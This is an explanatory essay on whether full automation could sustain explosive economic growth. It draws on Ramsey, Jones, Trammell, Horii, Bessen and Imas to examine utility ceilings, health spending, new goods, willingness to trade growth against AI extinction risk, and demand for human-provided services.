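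In Ramsey's illustration, a family reaches Bliss, which he sets at 8 units of utility, when it can spend £5,000 a year. A family with an income of £500 should live on £200 and save the other £300. Spending £200 gives it 3 units of utility, 5 short of Bliss, and spending another pound would add about a sixtieth of a unit. Ramsey's rule is to save the amount that, multiplied by this sixtieth, equals the shortfall of 5, which is £300. He admitted that this is far more than anyone would normally suggest. Patient people with a utility ceiling within reach therefore have a reason to save heavily, because doing so gets them near it sooner.

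His rule also shows that saving near the ceiling depends on the shape of the utility function. If utility is −1/x, saving always equals consumption, so both can grow forever. If utility is 1 − e^(−x), saving is always one unit a year. If marginal utility declines in a straight line to zero, saving is half the gap between consumption and the satiation point, so it falls toward zero as the gap closes.

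The limit on growth therefore comes from curvature that rises without end. Satiation is the extreme case, in which curvature becomes infinite at a finite level of consumption. Any utility function whose curvature rises this way is bounded, because its curvature, θ, eventually stays above 1. But many bounded functions have constant curvature and allow rapid growth forever. Trammell's guess that utility from today's goods is bounded therefore doesn't settle whether owners would stop building machines, which depends on how quickly their utility approaches the bound.

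With true satiation, the economy could even shrink. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas considers a case where the people with money are satiated and most others can't afford what the machines make. Firms would cut production and investment, and output would fall even though technology had made more output possible.

### Estimates of curvature

Economists estimate θ from several kinds of choices and get different answers. *Life and Growth* (Jones 2013) reviews much of this work. Studies of asset prices and labor supply suggest that θ is above 1, often above 1.5. The evidence is more mixed from studies of how people shift their spending over time when interest rates change. Most of those Jones cites find very little shifting, which implies a θ well above 1, but two find enough to put θ below 1.

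Another estimate comes from the value people place on their own lives. Economists infer this value from choices such as the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs. A richer person gets less utility from each dollar and so gives up more dollars for the same reduction in risk. In Jones's utility functions, a 1 percent rise in consumption raises the dollar value of a year of life by θ + 1/v percent, where v is that value divided by a year's consumption. He puts v at about 6 in the United States, based on $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for a year's consumption.

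Two studies that Jones cites found that the value of life rose about twice as fast as income over time, which by this formula puts θ near 1.8. Trammell and Jones, however, cite reviews of the literature in which a 1 percent rise in income raises the value of life by only 0.7 to 1.5 percent. That would put θ between about 0.5 and 1.3, so it is uncertain whether utility has a ceiling at all. With a 30 percent return, the saving rule gives growth of 16 percent if θ is 1.8 and 22 percent if it is 1.3. (Below about 0.97 the rule has no solution, because consumption would have to grow faster than capital possibly could.)

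On any of these estimates, people would choose growth far above today's. But the estimates describe people at roughly today's levels of consumption. After decades of fast growth, people's choices would depend on θ at consumption ten or a thousand times higher, and nobody has data on whether θ would stay the same.

### Buying longer lives

People who have enough things may still want more time to enjoy them. In Hall and Jones's simplest model, lifetime utility is the number of years lived multiplied by the utility of each year. More consumption can only raise a year's utility toward its ceiling, but another year of life adds a full year's utility however rich the person is.

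Suppose θ is 2 and a year's utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to the present American average. Consuming 1 percent more raises a year's utility by a sixth of a percent for someone at that average, and by about a seventieth of a percent for someone ten times richer. Living 1 percent longer raises lifetime utility by 1 percent for both. If medicine could lengthen life as readily as before, the ratio of health spending to other consumption should therefore be more than eleven times as high for the richer person.

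Medicine also has diminishing returns, so for Hall and Jones the outcome depends on whether the value of extra consumption falls faster than the effectiveness of extra health care. They use American death rates and health spending by age to estimate how fast that effectiveness falls. Health care rose from 5.2 percent of American spending in 1950 to 15.4 percent in 2000, while life expectancy rose from 68.2 to 76.9 years. In most of their projections, the best share to spend on health in 2050 is above 30 percent, and the full range is 23 to 45 percent. With nearly logarithmic utility, the best share would slowly decline instead.

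Other evidence also suggests that people value longer lives this highly. The economist William Nordhaus asked friends and colleagues whether they would rather have the health care of 2000 with the average income of 1900, or the reverse. According to the NBER Reporter (2013), he concluded from their answers and other evidence that the improvements in health care and income were about equally important. Health spending has also taken a rising share of GDP in every OECD country with data, despite very different insurance systems. Within the United States, though, people with higher incomes don't seem to spend a larger share on health. Hall and Jones suspect that insurance hides the effect because it leaves individuals with few choices.

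More recent figures partly support the projections. Trammell said in his interview with Epoch AI that the share of American GDP spent on health had fallen a little in recent years. Conversable Economist's *US Health Care Expenditures* (2025) also notes that the share appeared to have peaked in the 2010s, but says government forecasters expected it to start rising again. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *National Health Expenditures Continue to Rise* summarizes the forecasters' latest projections, in which the share rises from 18.4 percent in 2025 to 20.6 percent in 2034. If it kept rising at that pace, it would be a little under 25 percent in 2050, which is inside Hall and Jones's range but below their usual result.

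To examine whether this would slow growth, Jones models an economy in which workers and researchers can produce either ordinary consumption or life-saving goods, and progress is equally easy in both. As people get richer, there are fewer deaths left to prevent, but each life becomes more valuable relative to consumption. If θ is above roughly 1.3, the second effect is larger and nearly everyone eventually works on saving lives. Ordinary consumption then grows at 33 to 79 percent of the feasible rate, depending on the assumptions, with an average of 56 percent.

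GDP growth does not slow when growth in ordinary consumption does, because life-saving goods are part of GDP and grow as fast as is feasible. In one of Jones's simulations, growth in ordinary consumption eventually falls to 1.3 percent a year, while GDP growth rises from 1.9 to 3.2 percent. In his data, the health sector's share of American research spending rose from about 7 percent in 1960 to about 25 percent in 2007. His model predicts this kind of shift when θ is high, though research may have shifted toward health care because health spending grew for other reasons.

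After full automation, measured GDP growth would depend on how statisticians measure health care. Hall and Jones estimate that doubling health spending lowers death rates among adults by at most about 16 percent. If machines doubled the number of treatments every year, growth would look explosive if GDP measured treatments, but much slower if it measured the years of life that patients gained.

### Taking time off

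Free time, unlike health care, doesn't count in GDP. In Ramsey's theory, people work until the unpleasantness of the last hour equals the utility of what they earn from it. Suppose wages and consumption both double. If θ is 2, an hour's pay buys twice as much, but each extra unit of consumption adds a quarter as much utility, so the reward for the last hour falls by half and people work less. If θ is 1, the reward stays the same. If θ is below 1, the reward rises and people work more.

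In the late nineteenth century, full-time workers in industrial countries commonly worked around 3,000 hours a year. In several European countries they now work about half that. Halving working hours over 150 years lowers the growth of output per worker by a little under half a percentage point a year. The decline in hours is consistent with a θ somewhat above 1, although unions, taxes and labor laws also contributed to it.

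Full automation would remove this drag, since machines would do all the work and their owners could stop working without reducing output. Leisure could matter more during the transition, while a few essential tasks still need human workers. If those workers became rich from their investments, they might retire just when the rest of the economy depended on them most.

### When growth itself is dangerous

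Buying safety changes what the economy produces, but if growth itself puts lives at risk, people may have to choose between safety and growth. In Jones's "Russian roulette" model, each generation can do research that will probably raise consumption but has a small chance of killing everyone alive. If θ is below 1, each generation takes the gamble and growth continues, apart from the disasters. If θ is 1 or more, people eventually become rich enough to stop doing research. They stop even with logarithmic utility, which has no ceiling, because the decision depends on whether the value of life rises faster than consumption.

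*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) applies the same reasoning to AI. Suppose using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance each year of human extinction. Another year of use is worthwhile if the extra consumption is worth more than avoiding the risk of death. That holds until a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, compared with about 6 times today. With logarithmic utility, this ratio rises by 1 whenever the natural logarithm of consumption rises by 1, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, before people stop. If θ is 2, the ratio is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's, and it reaches 10 when consumption is 57 percent higher than today.

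The table compares these choices with the growth people would choose under the saving rule if growth were safe and capital earned 30 percent.

| Curvature | Growth chosen if it is safe | Years of risky 10% growth accepted | Total risk of extinction accepted | Resulting rise in consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% a year | 40 | 33% | 55-fold |
| 2 | 14.5% a year | 4.5 | 4% | 57% |
| 3 | 9.7% a year | 2.4 | 2% | 27% |

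People with a θ of 2 would let a safe economy grow at 14.5 percent forever, but would stop a dangerous one after less than five years. They would keep investing in the safe economy because they are trading consumption now for consumption later, and enough later consumption can always make up for its low marginal utility. Letting the dangerous economy grow would mean risking everything they have for almost no gain in utility once they are near its upper bound.

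Jones illustrates this with a hypothetical AI that would immediately deliver infinite consumption but carry a one-time risk of extinction. With a θ of 1.01, which is close to logarithmic utility, people would accept a risk of up to 93 percent. With a θ of 2, they would accept up to 7.1 percent, not much more than the 4.9 percent they would accept for ordinary consumption growth of 10 percent a year. With a θ of 3, they would accept at most 2.6 percent.

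People would accept a much higher risk of extinction if AI also lengthened their lives. Suppose it cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to half a percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. People with a θ of 2 would then accept a 29 percent risk of extinction, rather than 4.9 percent, in return for 10 percent growth. Additional years of life don't lose their value the way additional consumption does, so they can outweigh a risk to life.

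Jones says his figures for the yearly risk are "completely made up", and the results are very sensitive to them. At 2 percent a year instead of 1 percent, nobody in the table would use the AI. The model also leaves out spending on AI safety, which could reduce the risk while growth continues. Jones calculates what would be best for society as a whole, but competing companies or countries might take larger risks than citizens would choose. A strong preference for safety would therefore slow growth only if people could act on it together.

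### Why richer people might not become more cautious

Trammell agrees that there is probably a fair bit of truth in the argument that richer people will give up more consumption for safety. But in the Epoch AI interview, he points out that this argument assumes getting richer means having more of the same things. Sufficiently desirable new goods could make people less willing to give up consumption for safety. His examples include pills that prevent aging and wires to the brain that produce intense joy. Someone impatient enough might reasonably accept a higher chance of disaster to get them sooner.

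For example, someone with a θ of 2 who consumes ten times as much as the average American does today has a utility of 6.9 a year in Jones's units. Consuming 10 percent more would add only 0.01, so they would accept no more than a 0.15 percent risk of death for it. If new goods raised their utility to 10 and made each additional dollar add ten times as much utility as before, the same 10 percent would add 0.1, and they would accept a risk of up to 1 percent. They would accept more risk because the gain from extra consumption would grow tenfold, while the utility they could lose by dying would grow by less than half.

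New goods could affect saving in the same way. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods*, Trammell argues that people may save a lot even if marginal utility falls steeply at any given time, because their savings will buy products that don't exist yet. He also argues that standard growth models exaggerate how much future growth will turn people from consumption to other things.

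Trammell concedes that new goods have tended not to reverse the shift toward safety in the past, but his calculations with Jones suggest that new goods might have kept marginal utility from falling. If θ were 2 and no new goods had appeared, 2 percent annual growth in consumption would have lowered the marginal utility of spending by 4 percent a year, leaving it in 2024 at about a thirtieth of its 1940 level. Trammell and Jones instead use Ramsey's condition to infer the change from interest rates, and find that marginal utility hardly changed after adjusting for inflation. But the rate they use, the return on short-term government debt plus one percentage point, averaged only 0.9 percent a year after inflation. With the 6 percent return that Hall and Jones use and the same impatience of 1 percent, marginal utility would have fallen by about 5 percent a year.

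## Whether new goods keep raising the ceiling

If new goods can keep marginal utility from falling, then a ceiling on utility applies only to a given set of goods, and adding new ones raises it. The banker Nathan Rothschild is an example of how little money can do when the right good doesn't exist. In a passage reprinted in Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, Trammell and Jones put his fortune at about 0.6 percent of British national income. He died in 1836, at 58, of an infection that $10 worth of antibiotics could probably cure today. Kay (2014), in *Hard work and talent combine for sporting and business success*, adds that Rothschild had the best medical care in Europe, and that he had never taken a train, heard recorded music or made a telephone call.

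Trammell and Jones make the same point about living billionaires. Bill Gates presumably gains nothing by spending more on goods already for sale, but he gained when somebody invented the smartphone.

### One ceiling for each good

Trammell, in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, turns this into a model. Suppose people can choose among N goods that all cost the same, and curvature is 2 for each. Someone with x units of a good gets 1 − 1/x from it, so each good has a ceiling of 1. (Below one unit it gives nothing.) People spread their consumption evenly, so someone who consumes C units in all has a utility of

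N × (1 − N/C),

which can never exceed N. With 10 goods and 100 units, or 10 units of each, utility is 9. Ten times as many units would raise it to 9.9, and no number of units could raise it above 10. If ten more goods appear instead, the same 100 units give 5 of each good and a utility of 16. An extra unit of consumption also adds four times as much utility as before, because people are further from the ceiling of each good.

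If new goods keep appearing, utility can rise without limit even though each good can add only a limited amount. An economist who assumed a fixed list of 10 goods would instead conclude that all future growth could raise utility only from 9 to 10. This is why Trammell thinks the usual estimates understate what growth is worth.

In the Golden Horde, people can consume only horses, so N is 1. Trammell's intuition is that a person in the middle of modern American society is better off than a person in the middle of the Horde would be, even if he gave a million horses to the whole Horde. He compares people in the middle because one man with a million horses would feel like Genghis Khan and might be as happy as any modern American, a pleasure Trammell attributes to outranking everyone else.

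Not every new product raises the ceiling. A loaf of bread twice the usual size gives people nothing they couldn't get from two ordinary loaves. N should count only goods so different from the rest that no quantity of the others can replace them. Growth models with many products usually assume that no such goods exist. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) notes that in many of these models, a growing population doesn't speed up growth because its researchers spread out over more products. In such models, a smaller range of products would bring faster growth, and a permanent return to the variety of early modern times would be worth about as much as a hundredfold increase in output. A forum post, *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, finds that almost all models of this type imply that real GDP would become infinite in arbitrarily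 little time if the range of products shrank quickly enough. Few people would accept either loss of variety in exchange for the extra output, which suggests that at least some new goods are irreplaceable.

Economists often treat new goods as a source of error in inflation statistics. William Nordhaus proposed valuing a new good by finding the income at which people would be just as well off without it. Such an income exists for the bigger loaf, but not in the example above, where no income would let someone restricted to the first 10 goods reach a utility of 16. Trammell concludes that better inflation figures can't solve the problem, because no single quantity called "consumption" determines how well off people are in both periods.

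New goods also change what people's saving reveals about curvature. In this model, marginal utility depends on consumption per good, so the saving rule becomes

r − ρ = θ × (growth rate of consumption − growth rate of the number of goods).

Suppose the return on saving is 3 percent, impatience is 1 percent and consumption grows by 2 percent a year. Someone who ignored new goods would conclude that θ is 1 and utility has no ceiling. But if the number of goods grows by 1 percent a year, θ is actually 2, and the utility from each good has a ceiling. Trammell thinks this could help explain why people seem very averse to risk, which suggests a high θ, yet save for a future in which they expect to be richer, which suggests a low one. He mentions two rival explanations, that people want to keep up with ever richer neighbors and that they develop expensive habits. Either would keep people saving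 without raising the ceiling.

### What small risks of death reveal

Trammell and Jones look for evidence of rising utility in what people will pay for safety. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to do a job that kills one more worker in 10,000, they value a life at $1,000 times 10,000, or $10 million. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. It depends on how much people value a dollar as well as how much they value being alive:

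value of a life in dollars = remaining lifetime utility ÷ marginal utility of a dollar.

So if the value of a life doubles, either life has become twice as good or a dollar matters half as much. Interest rates help to separate the two. People who save according to Ramsey's condition let the marginal utility of a dollar fall each year by the interest rate minus their impatience. It follows that

growth of lifetime utility = growth of the value of a life − (interest rate − impatience).

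Inflation raises both the value of a life and the interest rate, so it cancels out, and so the calculation doesn't require a price index or a list of new goods.

In one version, Trammell and Jones combine estimates of the value of a life from census data for 1940 to 1980 with the $13.7 million that the US Department of Transportation now uses. Between 1940 and 2024, the value of a life rose by 6.0 percent a year in current dollars. With an average interest rate of 4.7 percent and impatience of 1 percent, the marginal utility of a dollar fell by 3.7 percent a year. Lifetime utility therefore rose by 2.3 percent a year, or sevenfold over the whole period. In another version, they assume that the value of a life rises in proportion to income, and lifetime utility rises by a factor of 5.1, compared with about 2 by the usual method.

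The result is very sensitive to the interest rate because an error in the rate compounds for 84 years. The table shows the income-based version.

| Interest rate used | Lifetime utility in 2024, as a multiple of 1940 |
|---|---|
| Treasury-bill rate | 11.9 |
| 1 point higher (main estimate) | 5.1 |
| 2 points higher | 2.2 |
| 3 points higher | 1.0 |
| 4 points higher | 0.4 |

In their main estimate, Trammell and Jones add one percentage point to the Treasury bill return because investors accept a lower return on these bills for their convenience. Accounting for investment risk could make utility growth negative, a problem their March 2026 draft does not resolve. How much the value of a life rises with income matters nearly as much. If a 1 percent rise in income raises the value of a life by 1.3 percent instead of 1 percent, the gain since 1940 is about 21-fold. If the value of a life rises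 by only 0.7 percent, there is hardly any gain.

The timing doesn't fit the new-goods explanation very well either. In the sevenfold version, lifetime utility grows by 10.1 percent a year in the 1940s and 7.4 percent in the 1960s, but falls by 0.5 percent a year from 1980 to 2024. Taken literally, these figures mean that American lives have become about a fifth worse since 1980, despite personal computers, the internet and smartphones. The decline may be an artifact of joining two sources, but then the sevenfold total is doubtful too. The income-based version avoids the join by assuming the relationship that the sevenfold version tries to measure.

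Even a correct figure would not isolate the effect of new goods, because the value of a life also reflects political freedom, crime and the climate. Trammell and Jones note that people may have become more averse to death, for instance because fewer believe in heaven. They call their calculation "just suggestive", which seems fair, since several changes other than a rising ceiling would also explain a large gain in lifetime utility.

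### Exponential growth from a trickle of goods

New goods may arrive slowly even if they raise the ceiling. Measured GDP can still grow exponentially if people invent only one important good every ten years.

In a hypothetical economy, the quantities of 100 established goods have stopped growing. Then a new good appears and takes a tenth of all spending for ten years. Each year its price falls by a third and people buy 50 percent more of it, which adds 5 percent to GDP. After ten years everyone has enough of it, and the next new good goes through the same cycle. GDP grows by 63 percent per decade, and after ten such goods it is about 132 times its starting level. People now have 110 goods to choose from instead of 100, and still spend 60 percent of their income on the same necessities.

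The figure of 132 is correct, because people did give up a tenth of their budgets for the first few units of each new good. But it doesn't mean the economy could make 132 times as much food or steel. Someone who wanted to use this economy to build factories might find it no more useful than the economy of a century earlier.

Horii works out when this kind of growth can last. New goods have to keep arriving, though not at an increasing rate. As each good ages, its quality-adjusted price has to fall relative to the prices of newer goods. And people must spend only a limited amount on very old goods. Liu and Moreira (2026) offer some support for the price condition, finding that new products enter above their sector's usual prices and then barely rise in price as they age, so inflation makes them cheaper relative to later arrivals.

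Horii gives an example in which one new drug appears each period. One dose sells at a price of 2 in the first period, two doses sell at a price of 1 in the next, and after that people take three doses per period for free. At current prices, each period's output is worth 4, while the previous period's output would be worth 1. GDP therefore grows by 300 percent every period, though output of any one drug never exceeds three doses per period. In a variant, each drug wipes out its disease after two periods, so demand for it disappears, and GDP grows by 50 percent per period.

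In general, the growth rate equals what buyers save from price declines over a product's life, divided by what they spend on it. In one of Horii's simulations, productivity in making a new good rises by 4 percent a year at first, then more and more slowly. Average growth across all goods settles at 2 percent a year. If research becomes 10 percent more productive, new goods arrive faster forever, but GDP growth rises only temporarily, because the stock of existing goods soon grows large enough that each year's new goods add the same percentage as before.

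In Horii's basic model, AI systems that invented ten times as many goods a year would not permanently raise GDP growth unless they also made the price of each good fall faster. This result depends on the simplifying assumption that more inventions don't help producers improve existing goods. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) propose a related model in which firms gradually run out of ways to improve their products, and newcomers with new technologies replace them. Long-run growth is also constant in this model, but its rate depends on how strongly the market rewards innovation.

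In Horii's basic model, utility, unlike GDP, rises in a straight line because each year's new goods eventually add the same amount. Even so, with the values from the simulation, people living at most 200 years from now would be better off than anyone restricted to today's goods could be at any income.

GDP can also grow steadily without any gain in utility. Horii considers goods that people value partly for being new, like fashionable clothes. If old goods lose their appeal as fast as new ones arrive, utility stays constant while GDP keeps growing. Advertising that makes new goods seem better than they are can raise measured growth as well. So we can't conclude from a long record of growth alone that the ceiling has risen.

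### Cloth, steel and cars

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, examines two centuries of American industry and finds that employment in textiles, steel and car manufacturing rose for decades while productivity improved, and then fell. In the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles increased nearly thirtyfold, but Americans bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the mills needed more workers. By 2011, the makers of cotton and synthetic fabrics employed 16,000 production workers, down from over 300,000 in 1958.

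Bessen explains the reversal by a change in how buyers respond to prices. When cloth is expensive, people buy it only for essential clothing. As it gets cheaper, they buy more clothes, then curtains, and eventually run out of uses they care about. The table gives his rough estimates of the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1 percent. People buy a good until its marginal utility matches its price, so the curvature θ is roughly 1 divided by this number. (Households rarely buy steel directly, so its θ is only an analogy.)

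| Good | Early response to price | Implied θ | Late response to price | Implied θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.5 | 0.02 (1995) | 50 |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.3 | 0.16 (1982) | 6 |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 | 0.15 (2007) | 7 |

Because θ starts below 1 and ends far above it, the estimates support the idea that a good first takes up a growing share of people's budgets and later a shrinking one. They also suggest that curvature rises as a good becomes plentiful. If so, growth would eventually stop if the list of goods stayed fixed.

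But Bessen doubts that people turned to new goods mainly because they had enough of the old ones. Sales of cloth took off after American mills adopted the power loom in 1814, steel after the Bessemer process arrived in 1856, and cars after Henry Ford introduced his assembly line in 1913. Inventions seem to have determined when people turned to each new good. Full automation could make these shifts happen faster, but only if machines keep finding goods like these.

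### Satisfaction and income

Happiness surveys offer another way to look for a ceiling. The same goods are on sale to everyone surveyed in a given year, so if those goods had a ceiling within reach, satisfaction should stop rising above some level of income. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000 a year, but that people's ratings of their lives overall kept rising with income.

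The psychologist Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau in *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021), which uses 1.7 million reports that 33,391 working Americans gave during their daily lives. Both kinds of well-being rose linearly with the logarithm of income, as steeply for high earners as for low earners. Macmillan Learning's *Can Money Buy Happiness* describes how Kahneman and Killingsworth then studied their disagreement together. According to Killingsworth, interviewed in Nautilus' *Does More Money Make Us Happier*, the plateau exists only among the unhappiest people. For the other 80 to 85 percent, a 10 percent rise in income goes with the same gain in happiness at every income level.

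Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) adds two groups of very wealthy people, of 49 and 2,129 members. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires* reports that average life satisfaction on a 7-point scale was just above 4 among low earners and close to 6 among the wealthy. The gap between the wealthy and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and low earners. On this evidence, very rich people are not obviously satiated, though Trammell and Jones presume that Gates is.

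Other surveys found otherwise. *Income raises human well-being indefinitely, but age consistently slashes it* cites an earlier analysis of the Gallup World Poll that found satiation around the world, though the citing paper's title states the opposite. A Korean study, *Understanding Key Predictors of Life Satisfaction in a Nationally Representative Sample*, finds that satisfaction hardly rises with household income above $76,000 per person, but very few people in the sample had that much. These surveys also don't show that money causes satisfaction. Swedish lottery winners, discussed in *More evidence that money can't buy happiness* (Sex, Drugs and Economics, 2022), provide better evidence. Winning lastingly raised their life satisfaction but did not detectably improve their happiness or mental health.

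If survey answers measured utility, a straight-line relationship between them and the logarithm of income would mean that θ is 1, so utility would have no ceiling even with today's goods. But answers on a 7-point scale can't go above 7, so the line has to bend eventually even if utility has no limit. Rich respondents may also enjoy being richer than others, which not everyone can be, even if AI makes the whole population rich.

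Comparing a country with itself over time removes that advantage. *Economic development and emotional well-being* recounts the economist Richard Easterlin's observation that average life satisfaction in the United States showed no clear upward trend despite substantial growth. One explanation is that people compare themselves with each other, and growth doesn't change the average person's rank. Another is that they compare their lives with the best life they can imagine, and new goods raise that standard. A score of 6 in 1950 might then describe a worse life than a 6 today. The value of a life avoids this problem because it compares living with dying. Lifetime utility could therefore have risen fivefold while reported satisfaction stayed flat, but surveys can't show whether the ceiling has gone up.

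### Could the list run out?

In Trammell's model, every new good has the same ceiling on the utility it can provide. If later goods have lower ceilings, total utility can stay bounded even if new goods never stop arriving. For example, if each year's new goods have ceilings 10 percent lower than those of the year before, total utility can never exceed ten times the most that the first year's goods can provide.

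There is some evidence that the value of additional new goods declines. *Trade in Ideal Varieties* proposes that as a market grows, new varieties become more similar to existing ones, so each adds less. A tenth flavor of ice cream, for example, helps only the few people who were unhappy with the other nine. Richer consumers partly offset this because they will pay more for a variety closer to what they want. But this argument covers new versions of familiar products, not new kinds of goods such as antibiotics.

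Measured growth need not slow even if the ceilings sum to a finite total. In Trammell's series of goods that become free one after another, every good has the same ceiling and GDP grows at a constant rate. If each year's goods instead have ceilings 10 percent lower than the previous year's, people still spend their money on whatever isn't free yet, and GDP grows at almost the same rate as before, but the growth adds less and less to utility. The incentive to save weakens, because the marginal utility of a dollar now falls by an extra 10 percent a year. Owners would need a return about ten percentage points higher to keep investing as before. A highly productive robot economy might offer that, at least while it has plenty of land and energy.

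So a ceiling over all possible goods would limit growth if it reduced saving enough, or if people turned to goods whose quantities grow slowly. How soon that might happen depends partly on what AI invents. Bessen thinks AI could meet wants that no product meets today, but could also saturate markets for financial, health and other services after a couple of decades. He points out that past forecasts of mass unemployment consistently missed the major new uses of technology. Anyone trying to predict which goods an automated economy would produce faces the same difficulty.

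Spending also influences which goods are invented. *The unequal gains from product innovations* finds that American firms introduced more new products for high-income households as those households' demand grew, and uses shifts in the income and age distributions to argue that the demand caused the inventions. If the same holds after full automation, machines will put the most effort into inventing goods that the owners want. GDP may not show whether those goods raise anyone's utility, but Trammell and Jones suggest that some of the benefit could appear in the value people put on staying alive.

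## Wants for things that machines cannot multiply

A fixed-supply good is one whose quantity machines can't increase, such as a natural beach or human attention. People never get closer to satiation in such a good, because its supply never grows. As everything else becomes plentiful, they offer more for it, so its price and its share of spending rise. But its quantity stays the same, so it adds nothing to GDP growth.

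Suppose fixed-supply goods take 10 percent of spending and machines make 30 percent more of everything else each year. GDP then grows by 0.9 × 30, or 27 percent. If fixed-supply goods come to take 90 percent of spending, GDP grows by 0.1 × 30, or 3 percent, even though machines still make 30 percent more of everything else each year. This is an extreme case of the Baumol effect.

The speed of the change depends on the curvature of utility, θ. If θ is 2, doubling machine-made goods cuts their marginal utility to a quarter, so spending on them falls by half relative to spending on fixed-supply goods.

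| Year | Machine-made goods, relative to the start | Spending share of fixed-supply goods | GDP growth | GDP, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 27% | 1 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 29% | 21% | 2.9 |
| 10 | 14 | 61% | 12% | 6.1 |
| 17 | 87 | 91% | 3% | 9.1 |
| 30 | 2,620 | 99.7% | 0.1% | 9.97 |

GDP in this economy can never pass ten times its starting level. By year 17, a day at the beach costs over 7,000 times as many machine-made goods as it did at the start. If θ were 1 instead, spending shares would never change and GDP would grow by 27 percent a year forever.

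The want behind this can be quite weak. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell gives people a utility of

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of goods that only humans can provide. Human goods can add at most 1 to a possible total of 11, and people could live well without them. But if each person always has one unit of L, human goods take 9 percent of spending when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. People don't come to love concerts more. They just have very little use for another doubling of everything else.

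### Beaches, paintings and flight paths

Trammell lists several things people want that machines might be unable to multiply, including the human touch, natural beaches, historical artifacts, cleared flight paths for private jets, and aspects of governance. He doesn't estimate how much people would spend on each. None is close to dominating the American economy now. Mining, which supplies natural resources for production, makes up 1.2 percent of GDP, and arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent.

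To limit GDP growth, land and artifacts would also need to count toward GDP. GDP measures what people produce in a year, so it includes the rent on a beach house but not the price of the land. The *Mona Lisa* might be worth about $900 million, but selling it would add only the dealer's fee to GDP. However high rich people bid up the prices of old paintings, they would barely affect measured growth unless they rented the paintings out or charged others to see them.

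### The relational sector

Human services are a much larger candidate. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Imas uses the term "relational sector" for the part of the economy where a human's involvement is part of what the buyer values. He includes nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers and hotel staff as well as artists. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he adds that a doctor could belong to the sector even if machines did everything except deliver the diagnosis, as long as patients would pay more to hear it from a person.

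Imas starts with farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2 percent now. As food got cheaper, people spent more of their money on other things. He cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75 percent of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. If people want more human service as they get richer, spending would move toward it even if relative prices didn't change.

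Household budgets suggest that people spend a larger share of their money on things that machines cannot multiply as they get richer. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, but the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas also points to Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store.

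He accepts that workers' share of total income may fall, and argues only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of a rich economy. He told Patel that economists lack the data to test this prediction. They would need to know how much more people will pay to keep a human in each part of a job, and how that changes with the price.

The supply of human service isn't strictly fixed either. A doctor who no longer fills in insurance forms can see more patients, and office workers who lose their jobs can become nurses. Output of the relational sector could therefore rise several-fold during the transition, before the number of people and the hours in their day limit it.

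### What people pay for a human maker

People generally say they prefer human work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many experiments in which participants rated a painting or a piece of music lower when they believed a machine had made it. They seem to value the maker's effort and the connection to another mind. In a survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, though people don't have to spend any money to give a rating or answer a survey.

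*Creative destruction* (2026) reports a market experiment with games designed by people and by AI. Consumers were willing to pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they didn't know who had designed each game, and 6.0 cents more when they did. The gap between these premiums is well within the range of chance. The experiment gives no evidence of an intrinsic preference for human-made games, though a cheap game may be the kind of product where buyers care least about the maker.

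In experiments by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints that existed either in one copy or in many. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent, but that of an AI-made print by only 21 percent. Imas thinks buyers assume an AI could always make the same thing again.

Whether people prefer a human or a robot also depends on the setting. *Human or Robot?* (2025) describes research in which customers of luxury services were less keen on robots than other customers were, because they wanted to feel superior to whoever served them. People buying something embarrassing, such as medicine for a sexually transmitted disease, preferred the robot because it wouldn't judge them.

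Even a large premium for human work wouldn't necessarily slow growth. Suppose a human-made print always sells for twice the price of a machine-made one. As machines make prints cheaper, the human-made print gets cheaper too, and its share of spending shrinks as machine-made prints multiply. Human work would come to dominate spending only if its premium grew faster than the quantity of machine-made goods. Experiments at today's prices can't show whether it would, and *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) treats whether even today's premium will last as an open question.

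### How much growth human-only goods would allow

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how far GDP could rise if people insisted on humans for some goods. Suppose a fraction f of goods is worthless unless a human provides them, and curvature is constant and above 1. Machines make everything else in unlimited quantities, and all the workers move into the human-only jobs. GDP then rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(θ ÷ (θ − 1)).

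| Fraction of goods that only humans can provide | θ = 1.2 | θ = 1.4 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64 million | 36,000 | 89 |
| 10% | 1 million | 3,200 | 32 |
| 25% | 4,100 | 128 | 8 |

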